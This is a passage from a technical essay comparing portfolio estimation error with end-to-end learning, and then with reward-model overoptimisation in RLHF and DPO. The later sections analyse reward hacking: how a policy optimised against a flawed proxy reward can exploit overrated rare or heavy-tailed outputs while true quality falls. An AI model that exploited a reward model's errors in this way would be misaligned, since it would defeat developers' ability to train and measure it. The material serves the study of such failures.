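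Wolf's backtest instead concerned an active manager, who tries to beat a benchmark index. Clients judge such a manager by the information ratio, which is the average return above the benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Frahm reports that shrinking the covariance matrix systematically outperformed resampling on US stock data from 1983 to 2002. Wolf resampled only the covariances, so the backtest did not test Michaud's standard procedure.

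Michaud objected to Fletcher and Hillier's test because a good strategy can do badly in any given period and a bad one can do well. A calculation with the test that DeMiguel and colleagues use to compare Sharpe ratios shows how serious this problem is. Suppose the true best portfolio has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.15 and an equally weighted one has a ratio of 0.12. The correlation between the best portfolio and any other equals the ratio of their Sharpe ratios, here 0.8. The standard error of the estimated difference in Sharpe ratios after n months is then about 0.64/√n.

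Even though the first investor makes no estimation error, a backtest would need about 1,740 months, or 145 years, of results to have an even chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. In the longest datasets of Gelmini and Uberti, 31 years of results remain after the first 120-month window, and the chance would be about 15%. A real method would capture only part of the difference, so it would be even harder to distinguish from equal weighting. A lack of significant wins in a backtest is therefore weak evidence that a method has no value. The plug-in rule's losses are more informative because they are large enough to distinguish from noise.

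Simulations avoid this problem because a computer can generate as many histories as needed. But their results apply only to the simulated market. Most simulations also treat the investor as a noise trader, which Frahm says is why resampling does better in simulations than in backtests. He concludes that neither kind of test can settle whether resampling is better than its rivals.

Backtests are more reliable for measuring instability, because turnover depends on the weights, which the researcher can calculate exactly. Frahm cites a 2005 study by Kohli that found no conclusive advantage in returns from resampling, but more stable portfolios and lower trading costs. In the 2024 replication, the plug-in portfolio of US sectors with a 120-month window traded 288% of its value each month. Banning short selling cut this to 22%, while the equally weighted portfolio traded only 2%.

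## Learning decisions end to end: theory and experiments

Most of the portfolios that lost to equal weighting were built by estimating inputs and then optimising. End-to-end learning instead trains the forecaster, or the portfolio itself, on the quality of the resulting decisions. This changes nothing for the simplest investor. For others it can help or hurt, depending mainly on whether the forecasting model is correct and how many parameters the investor fits.

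### Choosing a portfolio without forecasts

The most direct approach is to skip the forecast and choose the weights w that would have worked best over the past T months:

maximise over w: average of w'r_t − (γ/2) × variance of w'r_t

Here r_t is the list of returns in month t. The portfolio's average past return is w'µ̂ and its past variance is w'Σ̂w, so the solution is Σ̂⁻¹µ̂/γ, the same as the plug-in weights. The investor never wrote down a forecast but ends up with the same portfolio, and therefore the same inflated in-sample result and the same loss of true performance. Both problems come from fitting N weights freely to T noisy observations.

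A rule with fewer free numbers does change the result. In 2009 Michael Brandt, Pedro Santa-Clara and Rossen Valkanov proposed setting the weight of asset i in month t to

w_it = b_it + (1/N) a'x_it

where b_it is the asset's weight in a benchmark portfolio and x_it is a short list of its characteristics, such as company size and recent return. The investor standardises each characteristic so that it averages zero across the assets. The list a holds one coefficient for each characteristic, and these coefficients are the same for every asset and every month. The investor chooses them to maximise the average utility that the rule would have produced in the past.

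In a simple example with two assets, the benchmark holds half in each, and the only characteristic is +1 for the asset with the higher recent return and −1 for the other. A coefficient of a moves a/2 of the portfolio from the recent loser to the recent winner. This adds a times f to the return, where f is half the difference between the winner's next return and the loser's. Suppose that over ten years f averaged 0.2% a month with a standard deviation of 3%, and was uncorrelated with the benchmark. If γ is 3, the best in-sample coefficient is 0.002/(3 × 0.03²), or 0.74, which puts 87% of the portfolio in the recent winner and 13% in the loser. But the standard error of f's average is 0.27%, so even this single fitted coefficient has a standard error of about 1.0, which is larger than the estimate itself.

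The saving comes from estimating only a few coefficients. Each coefficient multiplies the return on a fixed trading strategy, so choosing K coefficients is like choosing K portfolio weights. If the benchmark is cash and the investor knows the covariances of the strategies, the estimation loss is K/(2γT) instead of N/(2γT). In the earlier ten-asset example, a rule with one coefficient would lose 0.14% a month to estimation error instead of 1.39%.

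However, the rule can reach only part of the attainable utility. If its single strategy captured half of θ², average utility would be 0.33% minus 0.14%, or 0.19% a month, compared with −0.72% for the plug-in portfolio. If it captured less than about a fifth, holding cash would be better. Like shrinkage, the rule adds some bias but reduces variance.

A very flexible rule has no such advantage. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, describe the extreme case, in which the rule can respond to market conditions in any way. If no two past months had identical conditions, the best-fitting rule picks the portfolio that did best in each past month, and its choices in new conditions are arbitrary. No rule can perform better in-sample, but that performance doesn't predict how the rule will do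 in the future.

### Training a forecaster on its decisions

Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas kept the forecaster but changed what it learns from. Their article "Smart 'Predict, then Optimize'" (2022) deals with problems in which the value of a decision is linear in the uncertain quantities, as a portfolio's return is. Let r be the actual returns, r̂ the forecast and w(r̂) the decision that looks best under the forecast. The decision loss is the return that the investor missed by acting on r̂:

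[highest value of w'r for any w] − w(r̂)'r

Suppose an investor must put everything in one of two funds, which later return 6.5% and 6.0%. A forecast of 9% and 5% has a total squared error of 7.25, but it leads the investor to choose the right fund, so its decision loss is zero. A forecast of 6.2% and 6.3% has a total squared error of 0.18, but it leads the investor to choose the wrong fund and earn half a percentage point less. Ordinary regression would favour the second forecast, while decision-focused training would favour the first.

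As Elmachtoub and colleagues note, this loss is discontinuous and not convex, which makes it hard to minimise. A small change in the forecast usually leaves the decision as it was, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow, and then the loss jumps when the decision flips. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a convex substitute that is never below the true decision loss:

[highest value of w'(2r̂ − r) for any w] − w(r)'(2r̂ − r)

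where w(r) is the decision that was best in hindsight. In the two-fund example, the substitute is zero for the first forecast and 0.7 for the second. It reaches zero once the forecast favours the right fund by at least half the true gap, so the forecaster has to do slightly better than put the funds in the right order.

Decision-focused training matters less to an investor who maximises the mean-variance utility U. Suppose the investor knows Σ and a model forecasts the next month's returns as m. The investor holds Σ⁻¹m/γ, and if the returns turn out to be r, the return minus the risk penalty is

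r'Σ⁻¹r/(2γ) − (r − m)'Σ⁻¹(r − m)/(2γ)

The first term does not depend on the forecast. The second is the squared forecast error, weighted by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method, minimises the same weighted error when returns are normally distributed. Training on decisions and training on forecasts therefore produce the same model, however simple or complicated it is. The resulting models can differ if the investor cannot sell short, uses the wrong covariance matrix or trains the forecaster on unweighted squared error.

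### Correct and incorrect models

Elmachtoub and colleagues compare three ways of using n observations. Let c(w, z) be the loss from decision w when the outcome is z. A statistical model with parameters β assigns outcome z probability p_β(z), and w_β is the best decision if that model is true.

- The two-stage method chooses β to maximise the average of log p_β(z) over the data, then uses w_β.
- The integrated method chooses β to minimise the average of c(w_β, z) over the data, then uses w_β.
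- The direct method chooses w to minimise the average of c(w, z) over the data, with no model.

They judge each method by its regret, the true expected cost of its decision minus the lowest possible expected cost. If some value of β describes the world correctly, all three regrets fall towards zero in proportion to 1/n, but in large samples the two-stage method does at least as well as the integrated method, which does at least as well as the direct one. This ordering holds for the whole distribution of regret as well as its average, so the two-stage method's regret is no more likely than the others' to exceed any given threshold.

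The reason is that expected cost is nearly flat around the best decision, so regret is approximately a quadratic function of the errors in β:

regret ≈ ½(β̂ − β)'H(β̂ − β)

The matrix H is the same for the two-stage and integrated methods, so the method with smaller errors in β performs better. The Cramér–Rao bound implies that maximum likelihood has the smallest errors in large samples. The integrated method uses only the features of the data that affect cost, although other features would also help estimate β.

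The ordering reverses when no value of β is correct. With unlimited data, the two-stage method converges to the parameters that bring the model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, while the integrated method converges to those that lead to the best decisions the model can produce. The integrated method's remaining regret is therefore no larger than the two-stage method's, and the direct method's regret goes to zero.

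*Optimizer's Information Criterion* contains an example with two assets. Their true expected returns are 1 and 2, their variances are both 4 and their correlation is 0.5, but the forecasting model assumes that they are uncorrelated. The investor minimises the average of e^(−w'r) plus a penalty on large positions. The two-stage method gives positions of 0.21 and 0.42, while the best positions are 0.04 and 0.41. Its expected returns are right, but it holds too much of the first asset because assuming zero correlation overstates the benefit of diversification. The true expected value of the investor's objective is 0.69, compared with a minimum of 0.65, and more data would not eliminate the difference.

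The integrated method makes the same wrong assumption but still finds the best positions by setting the expected returns to 0.17 and 0.91, which compensates for the missing correlation. These forecasts are far too low, so they would be useless for any other purpose.

Simulations by Elmachtoub and colleagues show the same reversal with only 10 to 50 observations. In a small portfolio problem, the two-stage method did best and the direct method worst when the model had the right standard deviations. The ranking reversed when the model assigned those standard deviations to the assets in reverse order. In another experiment, a shop decided how much of each of five products to stock. As the assumed variability of demand moved away from the truth, the ranking changed gradually, and the regret of the two-stage and integrated methods stopped falling with more data.

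Yichun Hu, Nathan Kallus and Xiaojie Mao (2022) reached a similar conclusion for linear problems such as choosing between two funds. According to Elmachtoub and colleagues, they showed that the two-stage method's regret can shrink much faster when the model is correct. The two-fund case suggests why. A forecast with a typical error of δ leads to the wrong choice only when the true gap between the funds is smaller than about δ. The probability of such a small gap is roughly proportional to δ, and each mistake loses at most about δ, so the average loss is proportional to δ². If δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

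These results apply to large samples, and Elmachtoub and colleagues warn that a correct model may need so many parameters that a simpler, incorrect one does better with limited data. This problem is severe for investors. Every model of returns is wrong to some degree, which favours integrated training, but the loss from a wrong model stays constant as the sample size n grows, while the loss from estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With ten years of monthly returns, the loss from estimation error can easily be larger. The number of parameters may then matter more than whether the investor trains them on forecasts or on decisions.

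### Optimism after end-to-end fitting

End-to-end fitting does not remove the optimism of in-sample results, but *Optimizer's Information Criterion* shows how to estimate it and subtract it. For a cost without constraints that the investor minimises directly, the average optimism is approximately

(1/n) × trace(H⁻¹J)

H is now the curvature of the expected cost with respect to the fitted parameters, and J is the covariance matrix of the cost's slopes at the individual observations. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

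For an investor who knows Σ and chooses N weights directly, H = γΣ and J = Σ, so the trace is N/γ and the optimism is N/(γT). This equals the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample utility that follows from Kan and Zhou's analysis, which is 2.78 percentage points a month in the ten-asset example. The general formula therefore includes the portfolio result as a special case. When a statistician fits a correct model by maximum likelihood, the trace is the number of parameters, and the formula gives the Akaike information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models.

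The optimism arises because each observation influences both the decision and its score. It is large when an observation moves the fitted parameters in the direction that improves the score on that observation. Direct fitting always does this, because it adjusts the parameters to improve the score, but fitting a forecasting model often moves them in directions that hardly affect the score.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang, who developed the criterion, measured the optimism of several methods in a simulated market with ten assets and 50 observations. The figures are in units of the objective being minimised, which is the portfolio's variance minus its return plus a penalty on large weights.

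| Method | Numbers fitted | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|
| A separate weight for each asset | 10 | 0.091 |
| The same, using the worst case over similar distributions | 10 | 0.089 |
| One weight for each of two asset classes | 2 | 0.070 |
| One weight for all the assets | 1 | 0.036 |
| Two-stage, with a normal model of independent returns | 20 | 0.030 |

The two-stage method fits the most parameters but has the least optimism, even though its model is wrong. Guarding against the worst case barely reduces optimism in this setting. But low optimism does not guarantee a good decision. In the two-asset example above, the two-stage method also had less optimism than the other two methods but chose worse positions. Constraints also reduce optimism, for much the same reason that a ban on short selling acts as shrinkage.

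Correcting the optimism of in-sample results helps an investor choose between methods or settings. In a test with five assets and 100 observations, the investor had to pick the best limit on the size of the weights. The investor picked it in 6% of 200 trials using uncorrected in-sample results and in 65% using corrected ones. Ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the portfolio to nine tenths of the data and tests it on the rest, succeeded in 63% but took about ten times as much computing. The correction needs a smooth objective and a nearly exact optimum. It is also unreliable for neural networks with more parameters than observations, which limits its use for language models.

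Investors can avoid this kind of optimism by testing on later data, because markets record the returns of assets they did not hold. Many other decisions leave no such record; a hospital that gives a patient one treatment, for example, never learns how the patient would have done on another. Researchers often predict the missing outcomes with a model, choose the policy that looks best under it, and then use the same model to estimate that policy's benefit.

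Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that reported benefits from such policies. All but two used a model to evaluate the policies. Many gave no justification for this, while others cited accurate predictions, random assignment in the original data, a flexible model or sample splitting. In sample splitting, the model used to choose the policy is trained on one half of the data and the model used to evaluate it is trained on the other.

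Bastani and colleagues prove that the reported benefit can still be far too high when all these conditions hold. Sample splitting protects against random errors, which differ between the two halves of the data, but not against errors that both models share. For example, suppose that 30% of a group of refugees find work in city A and 20% in city B, and that officials have rarely sent the group to B. A flexible model usually pulls estimates based on little data towards the overall average, so it might put B's rate at 35%. The optimiser then sends the group to B for an apparent gain of five percentage points, when the move actually lowers their employment rate by ten. A second model with the same tendency, trained on the other half of the data, would also show a gain.

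To see how large the effect can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no policy could beat random assignment. The standard method still gave a stable estimated gain in employment of around 60%. Published studies of real programmes had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation does not show that the real gains were zero, and one of the teams responded with new estimates that do not depend on a model's predictions. Such estimates use only the cases in which the new policy would have made the same assignment as officials did, and give more weight to assignments that were unlikely. They are unbiased if officials assigned people at random with known probabilities, but they become very noisy when there are many options.

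### Portfolio experiments

Experiments with market data do not clearly favour end-to-end training. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Economic Value of Mean Squared Error*, cite a 2023 study by Andrew Butler and Roy Kwon in which forecasting and optimising in one step outperformed the usual two-stage approach. They also note that Ledoit and Wolf's covariance shrinkage does well in many applications, but that a 2017 version designed to give a good portfolio does better.

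Cai and colleagues' own results suggest that the choice of loss often makes little difference. They compare two measures of error in estimated portfolio weights, the squared error and the decision loss, which is the expected loss of out-of-sample utility. The decision loss is exactly γ/2 times the squared error when the latter is weighted by the covariance matrix Σ. Without that weighting, the relationship is still linear and very nearly proportional.

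They also used each loss to decide how far to shrink a portfolio towards cash or towards the minimum-variance portfolio. The two losses led to similar amounts of shrinkage, though squared error usually led to slightly more. Out-of-sample performance was also similar across several sets of market data.

This agreement is not guaranteed. Take the earlier illustration with two assets, whose true expected returns are both 6% and whose correlation is 0.8, and suppose the investor knows Σ and has ten years of data. Holding a fraction 0.33 of the plug-in portfolio minimises the decision loss, while holding 0.09 minimises the unweighted squared error. Average utility is 0.56% a year with the first fraction and 0.26% with the second. Unweighted squared error counts all mistakes in the weights equally, including mistakes in the long-short position between two similar assets, which are large but add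 little risk. Minimising it therefore shrinks the whole portfolio too much.

This comparison measures squared error in the portfolio weights, after optimisation, rather than in the return forecasts. The accuracy of return forecasts is a weaker guide to profit. Cai and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Cenesizoglu and Timmermann, which found a positive but generally weak relationship between a forecasting model's accuracy and its value to an investor. They also cite Kelly and co-authors' finding that an investor can profit from forecasts that have a larger squared error than a simple benchmark. Decision-focused training of forecasters therefore has more room to help than the results on shrinkage suggest.

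Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because it requires turning the investor's objective into a reward for each period. Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning*, study an investor who cares about the mean and variance of final wealth. A simple reward, equal to each period's gain minus a penalty for its risk, leaves out the connection between current returns and later opportunities. The agent therefore does not learn to hedge against events that cause a loss now and also reduce future gains.

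Tavakoli and colleagues tested this in small simulated markets where they could compute the ideal policy. They increased the data from 128 to 8,192 samples for each combination of date and market state. With a reward that included the missing connection, the average distance between the agent's positions and the ideal ones fell from 1.44 to 0.16. With the simple reward, it fell only from 1.50 to 0.59. More data reduced the estimation error but could not correct the misspecified reward.

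The corrected reward gave a similar result with neural networks, reducing the distance by 59%. The reduction was 33% with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Liu and colleagues describe as one of the most widely used algorithms in RLHF.

The benefit did not carry over to real returns in a separate test, where Tavakoli and colleagues formed monthly portfolios of 10, 30 and 49 US industries from 1990 to 2025. They adjusted the reward so that maximising it gave exactly the portfolio that was best under the estimated means and covariances, but realised performance did not improve. The target portfolio depended on average returns over only 120 months, so matching it more closely also reproduced more of its estimation error.

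### DPO and two-stage reward training

Developers who train language models on people's preferences face a similar choice between two-stage RLHF and one-stage DPO. But unlike decision-focused training, DPO maximises the likelihood of people's recorded choices, as reward modelling does. The comparison below is inferred from the two methods' formulas, not from experiments.

DPO gives the same answer as training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it, if the reward model and the policy are both flexible enough to fit any set of preferences. Suppose that two responses to a prompt are equally good, that the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and that 11 out of 15 people happen to prefer response A. A split at least this uneven occurs by chance about 12% of the time. Both methods estimate that A's reward is higher by log(11/4), or 1.01. With a penalty strength τ of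 0.5, both produce a policy that gives A 88% of the time, and with a τ of 0.1 both give it more than 99.99% of the time. DPO therefore amplifies the same estimation error, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model.

The methods differ when one model can make a distinction that the other cannot. Suppose 90% of users' prompts are quick questions, for which a long answer has a reward 1 lower than a short one. The other 10% are hard problems, for which a long answer has a reward 3 higher. The comparison data are plentiful but contain equal numbers of each kind of prompt. The reference policy gives long and short answers equally often, and τ is 1.

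In the first case, the policy is too limited to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. People prefer the long answer in 61% of comparisons, so DPO trains the policy to give long answers 61% of the time. A reward model that can tell the prompts apart learns both reward differences. RLHF then averages them over the prompts that users send, which gives −0.6, and the policy gives long answers 35% of the time. The two-stage method does better mainly because it can use the right mix of prompts. If the comparison data had the same 90:10 mix as users' prompts, DPO would give long answers 34% of the time, almost the same as RLHF.

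If the reward model is the limited one instead, and learns a single preference for long answers, RLHF produces a policy that gives long answers 61% of the time to both quick questions and hard problems. DPO with a capable policy gives them to 27% of quick questions and 95% of hard problems, which are the ideal proportions. RLHF is therefore better when the reward model captures preferences that the policy cannot represent, and DPO is better when a simple reward model would miss distinctions that the policy can learn.

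A simple reward model has another advantage when data are limited. Developers often have only one comparison for each pair of responses. A completely flexible policy can fit such data ever more closely by reducing the probability of each rejected response towards zero, and no positive value of τ prevents this. A completely flexible reward model has the same weakness, because the estimated gap between the two responses' rewards can grow without limit.

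A reward model that scores responses by a limited set of shared features can combine evidence from many prompts, much as the portfolio rule of Brandt and his co-authors combines evidence from many assets. Liu and colleagues describe such a model, whose score is a weighted sum of features taken from the language model. Fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. A LLaMA model with seven billion parameters provides 4,096 features, so even this simple reward model needs many comparisons. In practice, developers usually train the reward model's other parameters too, which loses much of the advantage of using a limited set of features.

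## What the portfolio mathematics predicts for a learned reward

Kan and Zhou's formulas show how much an investor loses by optimising over estimated returns. The same kind of calculation works for a language model trained on an estimated reward if the rewards and their errors are normally distributed. The calculation below is derived from the penalised objective of RLHF and is not a published result. Experiments can test its predictions.

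### A Gaussian model of reward training

Suppose the reference policy's responses have true rewards r that follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance s². The reward model gives each response the score r + ε, where the error ε is also normal, has variance e² and is independent of r. Both r and ε average zero under the reference policy, so any positive average after training is a gain. Training maximises

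average of (r + ε) − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy weights each of the reference policy's responses by e^((r + ε)/τ). Doing this to a normal distribution moves its mean by its variance divided by τ and leaves the variance unchanged. The average true reward therefore rises by s²/τ, while the average error rises from zero to e²/τ. The KL divergence is (s² + e²)/(2τ²), so the penalty comes to (s² + e²)/(2τ). Subtracting it gives

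objective according to the proxy = s²/(2τ) + e²/(2τ)

true objective = s²/(2τ) − e²/(2τ)

A perfect reward model would attain s²/(2τ). These are the portfolio formulas with τ in place of the investor's risk aversion γ, s² in place of θ², and e² in place of N/T. The formulas match because the KL divergence between these normal distributions grows with the square of the shift in the mean, just as a portfolio's variance grows with the square of its positions. An error makes the optimiser incur a KL penalty for a shift that brings no true gain. If e² exceeds s², the trained policy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy.

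### Published bounds on the loss

Statistical results on KL-penalised learning support the loss term, e²/(2τ). *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that the loss of true objective equals τ times the KL divergence of the learned policy from the ideal one. In the Gaussian model this divergence is e²/(2τ²), which gives the same loss. The paper also proves that the loss is at most the variance of the reward error, over the responses of a policy between the learned and ideal ones, divided by τ. This bound does not require normal distributions. In the Gaussian model it equals e²/τ, twice the exact loss.

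If the squared error is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so is the loss. Zhao and colleagues find that reducing the loss to a small amount δ takes a number of ratings proportional to 1/(τδ), whereas earlier analyses required a number proportional to 1/δ². Halving the loss therefore takes twice as much data instead of four times. The investor's loss, N/(2γT), depends on data in the same way.

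Comparisons between responses may be much less informative than ratings. When people compare responses, the amount of data required for the guarantee of Zhao and colleagues includes a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 148 when B is 5. If one response is far better than another, almost everyone prefers it, so the comparison reveals little about the size of the difference.

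*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who repeatedly picks one of N options and sees a noisy reward. In the worst case, the learner's total loss over T rounds grows at least in proportion to N log T/τ, and the loss of the paper's algorithm is larger by at most roughly another factor of log T. The portfolio formula also implies logarithmic growth. If an investor who knows Σ re-estimates the expected returns every month, the monthly losses of N/(2γt) add up to about N log T/(2γ) over T months. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the logarithmic growth to problems where the best choice depends on context or involves several steps.

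The parallel fails when the penalty is weak. Ji and colleagues show that once τ is below about √(N/T), the total loss grows like √(NT) and no longer depends on τ. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, which limits the loss an error can cause, whereas e²/(2τ) in the Gaussian model grows without limit as τ approaches zero. Ji and colleagues also warn that a learner can do well on the penalised objective without doing well on reward alone, because a strong penalty keeps even the optimal policy for that objective close to the reference.

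### What happens if KL divergence is not a cost

An investor dislikes variance for its own sake, but developers may use the KL penalty only to guard against errors in the reward model. Moving away from the reference policy may have real costs, such as a loss of knowledge or variety that the reward model does not measure. A developer who cares only about the true reward would instead ask how much of it a given amount of KL divergence buys. For a budget of K nats, the Gaussian model gives

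gain according to the proxy = √(s² + e²) × √(2K)

true gain = [s²/√(s² + e²)] × √(2K)

When s² is 1 and e² is 2.08, the ratio of noise to signal is the same as it was for the investor with ten assets and 120 months of data.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gain according to the proxy | True gain | True gain with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.51 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
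| 8 | 7.02 | 2.28 | 4.00 |
| 18 | 10.53 | 3.42 | 6.00 |

Reaching 2 nats requires a τ of 0.88. The true reward rises by 1.14, but the true objective is −0.62 after subtracting the KL penalty, so the training leaves the developer worse off only if KL divergence counts as a harm in itself. Independent normal errors reduce the gain in true reward but never make it negative, however large e² is. The plug-in investor, by contrast, can end up worse off than someone who holds no risky assets, because the variance of the portfolio does harm the investor.

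The square root of K also appears in results that do not assume normal rewards. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the gain in reward grows no faster than √K if the reward's tails under the reference policy are no fatter than a normal distribution's. The limit on the true gain is lower when the proxy overestimates. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar limit of R√(K/2) for rewards between 0 and R. Both results are upper limits, so neither guarantees any true gain.

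Best-of-N selection follows nearly the same curve. Its KL divergence is at most log N − 1 + 1/N, which is about 2 nats for 19 responses. In the Gaussian example, the best-scoring of 19 responses has an average proxy reward of 3.24 and an average true reward of 1.05.

### Five predictions

If real reward models behave like the Gaussian model, the following should hold. These are inferences from the formulas.

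1. The proxy overstates the true gain, and the overstatement grows with optimisation. In the example it is 1.19 at 0.5 nats, 2.37 at 2 nats and 4.74 at 8 nats.
2. More preference data narrows the gap. If doubling the data halves e², then at 2 nats the proxy's gain falls from 3.51 to 2.86 while the true gain rises from 1.14 to 1.40. Training looks less successful but works better.
3. Re-estimating the reward from new data changes the behaviour that training selects. Two equally accurate reward models with independent errors would lead to policies 2.7 nats apart, although each policy is only 2 nats from the reference.
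4. Shrinkage towards the reference policy helps when KL divergence is a real cost. Averaging several reward models helps only against errors that they do not share.
5. A fall in the true reward requires something that the Gaussian model leaves out.

The ideal shrinkage factor is the same as for the investor, s²/(s² + e²), which is 0.32 here. Multiplying every score by this factor has the same effect as roughly tripling τ. At the original τ of 0.88, it raises the true objective from −0.62 to 0.19, compared with 0.57 for a perfect reward model. But this shrinkage doesn't help a developer with a fixed KL budget, because multiplying all the scores by the same number does not change which policy is best at a given distance from the reference.

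When developers average m reward models, the variance of the error is the shared variance plus 1/m of the unshared variance. With five models and a budget of 2 nats, averaging raises the true gain from 1.14 to 1.68 if the models share none of the error variance, and to 1.33 if they share half. If they share all of it, the gain stays at 1.14. Resampled portfolios have the same weakness, since they all contain the errors in the original estimates. Averaging reward models is therefore likely to help less than expected when all the models are trained on data containing the same people's mistakes.

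### When the true reward can fall

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) expresses the gain in true reward as the covariance, under the reference policy, between a response's true reward and the weight that training gives it. A related formula shows that weakening the penalty raises the true reward if it is positively correlated with the proxy across the current policy's responses, and lowers it if the correlation is negative.

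In the Gaussian model, independent errors cannot make the true reward fall. The training weight e^((r + ε)/τ) is the product of e^(r/τ) and e^(ε/τ), so r and ε remain independent after training. The covariance between the true reward and the proxy is then the variance of r, which cannot be negative. The same argument holds for other distributions if extreme scores are rare enough for the average weight to be finite.

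A constant correlation between error and quality can make the true reward fall, but it is not enough to produce overoptimisation, in which the true reward rises first and then falls. If r and ε are jointly normal, the true reward falls from the start when their correlation is below −s/e (−0.69 in the example) and otherwise never falls. Overoptimisation requires the relationship between scores and quality to be different among the highest-scoring responses.

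The toy model described earlier, from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that the location of the errors matters. Both of its proxies have a largest overestimate of 0.9, but the true reward rises before it falls only when the proxy overrates rare outputs. Very strict selection by that proxy's scores lowers the true reward towards 0.10. With the proxy that overrates a common output, even a restricted form of optimisation with a single adjustable setting lowers the true reward to 0.04, while the proxy score is 0.87. Staying close to the reference policy offers little protection when the overrated output is already common under that policy.

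Stronger selection on a proxy can lower true quality even if the proxy's errors average zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right for very good and very bad responses, but its error has a variance of 4 for responses within one standard deviation of the mean. If a system keeps only responses that score above 1, their average true quality is 0.74. If it keeps only those that score above 4, the average drops to 0.32, because nearly all such high scores belong to mediocre responses that the proxy overrated. Kwa and colleagues state that the average goes to zero as the threshold rises further. A direct calculation shows that it slowly climbs towards 1, but this is still far worse than with independent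 errors, for which it would grow without limit.

Misspecification can create the same pattern without any noise. Suppose that raising the confidence of a model's tone to a level x changes the true quality of its answers by x − x²/2 and changes the ratings people give them by 2x − x²/2. Raising x from 0 to 1 improves both. Raising it from 1 to 2 increases the gain in ratings from 1.5 to 2 but reduces the gain in true quality from 0.5 to 0. Collecting more ratings from the same people would only give a more precise estimate of where ratings peak, at x = 2, when true quality peaks at x = 1.

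*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point at which the true reward starts to fall the "hacking threshold", and gives conditions under which there is at most one such point. Without such conditions, the true reward could rise and fall several times, for instance if responses alternated between good and bad as their scores rose. In that case, a developer who sees the true reward fall cannot be sure that further training would only reduce it further, or that an early rise will last.

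### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily small. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence leaves its average almost unchanged. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

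Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such scores in 1% of responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average score by at least about 10 at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Producing scores above 100,000 in 0.01% of responses gives the same increase for about 0.002 nats. If scores were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, producing scores above 1,000 in 1% of responses would require about 5,000 nats.

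Heavy-tailed errors can erase a gain in true quality even when they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that keeps only responses scoring above a rising threshold. If the errors have much heavier tails than true quality, the average quality of the kept responses eventually returns to that of the reference policy. A very high score then almost always results from a huge error and is not evidence of the response's quality. If the errors are instead independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true reward grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens, as in the Gaussian model.

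These theorems show that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find them. Capping the score rules out such policies but creates other dangers. Kwa and colleagues point out that real financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading system whose rewards were bounded would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

They also looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models. The first model's scores on 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) looked approximately normal. So did the scores of the second, Starling 7B-alpha, on 16,000 texts written by a language model, although its results on random sequences were less clear. They then searched for sequences that Starling overrated and found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Training a model to produce this sequence 1% of the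 time would be a very inefficient exploit, because it would raise the average score by about 0.02 for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model.

The test cannot rule out rarer and more extreme errors, but it suggests heavy tails do not explain most overoptimisation in models of this kind. Kwa and colleagues think a link between error and quality more likely caused the falls in true reward that Leo Gao and co-authors measured in 2023. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao's team used, might have had heavier tails than the public ones.

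### Responses on which there are few data

The Gaussian model assumes that the error has the same variance for every kind of response. A real reward model is trained on many examples of common responses and few of rare ones. Suppose its typical error is 0.1 on ordinary responses but 3 on an unusual type that makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's output. The average squared error is then only 0.019, while the squared error on the unusual type is 9, about 470 times as large. Training will shift the policy toward whichever unusual responses the reward model overrates.

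This gives up the gains the policy had made among ordinary responses. Unusual responses also seem likely to be worse on average, since the reference policy learned to imitate good responses and presumably avoids many kinds of response because they are bad. If so, the true reward can fall below its starting value.

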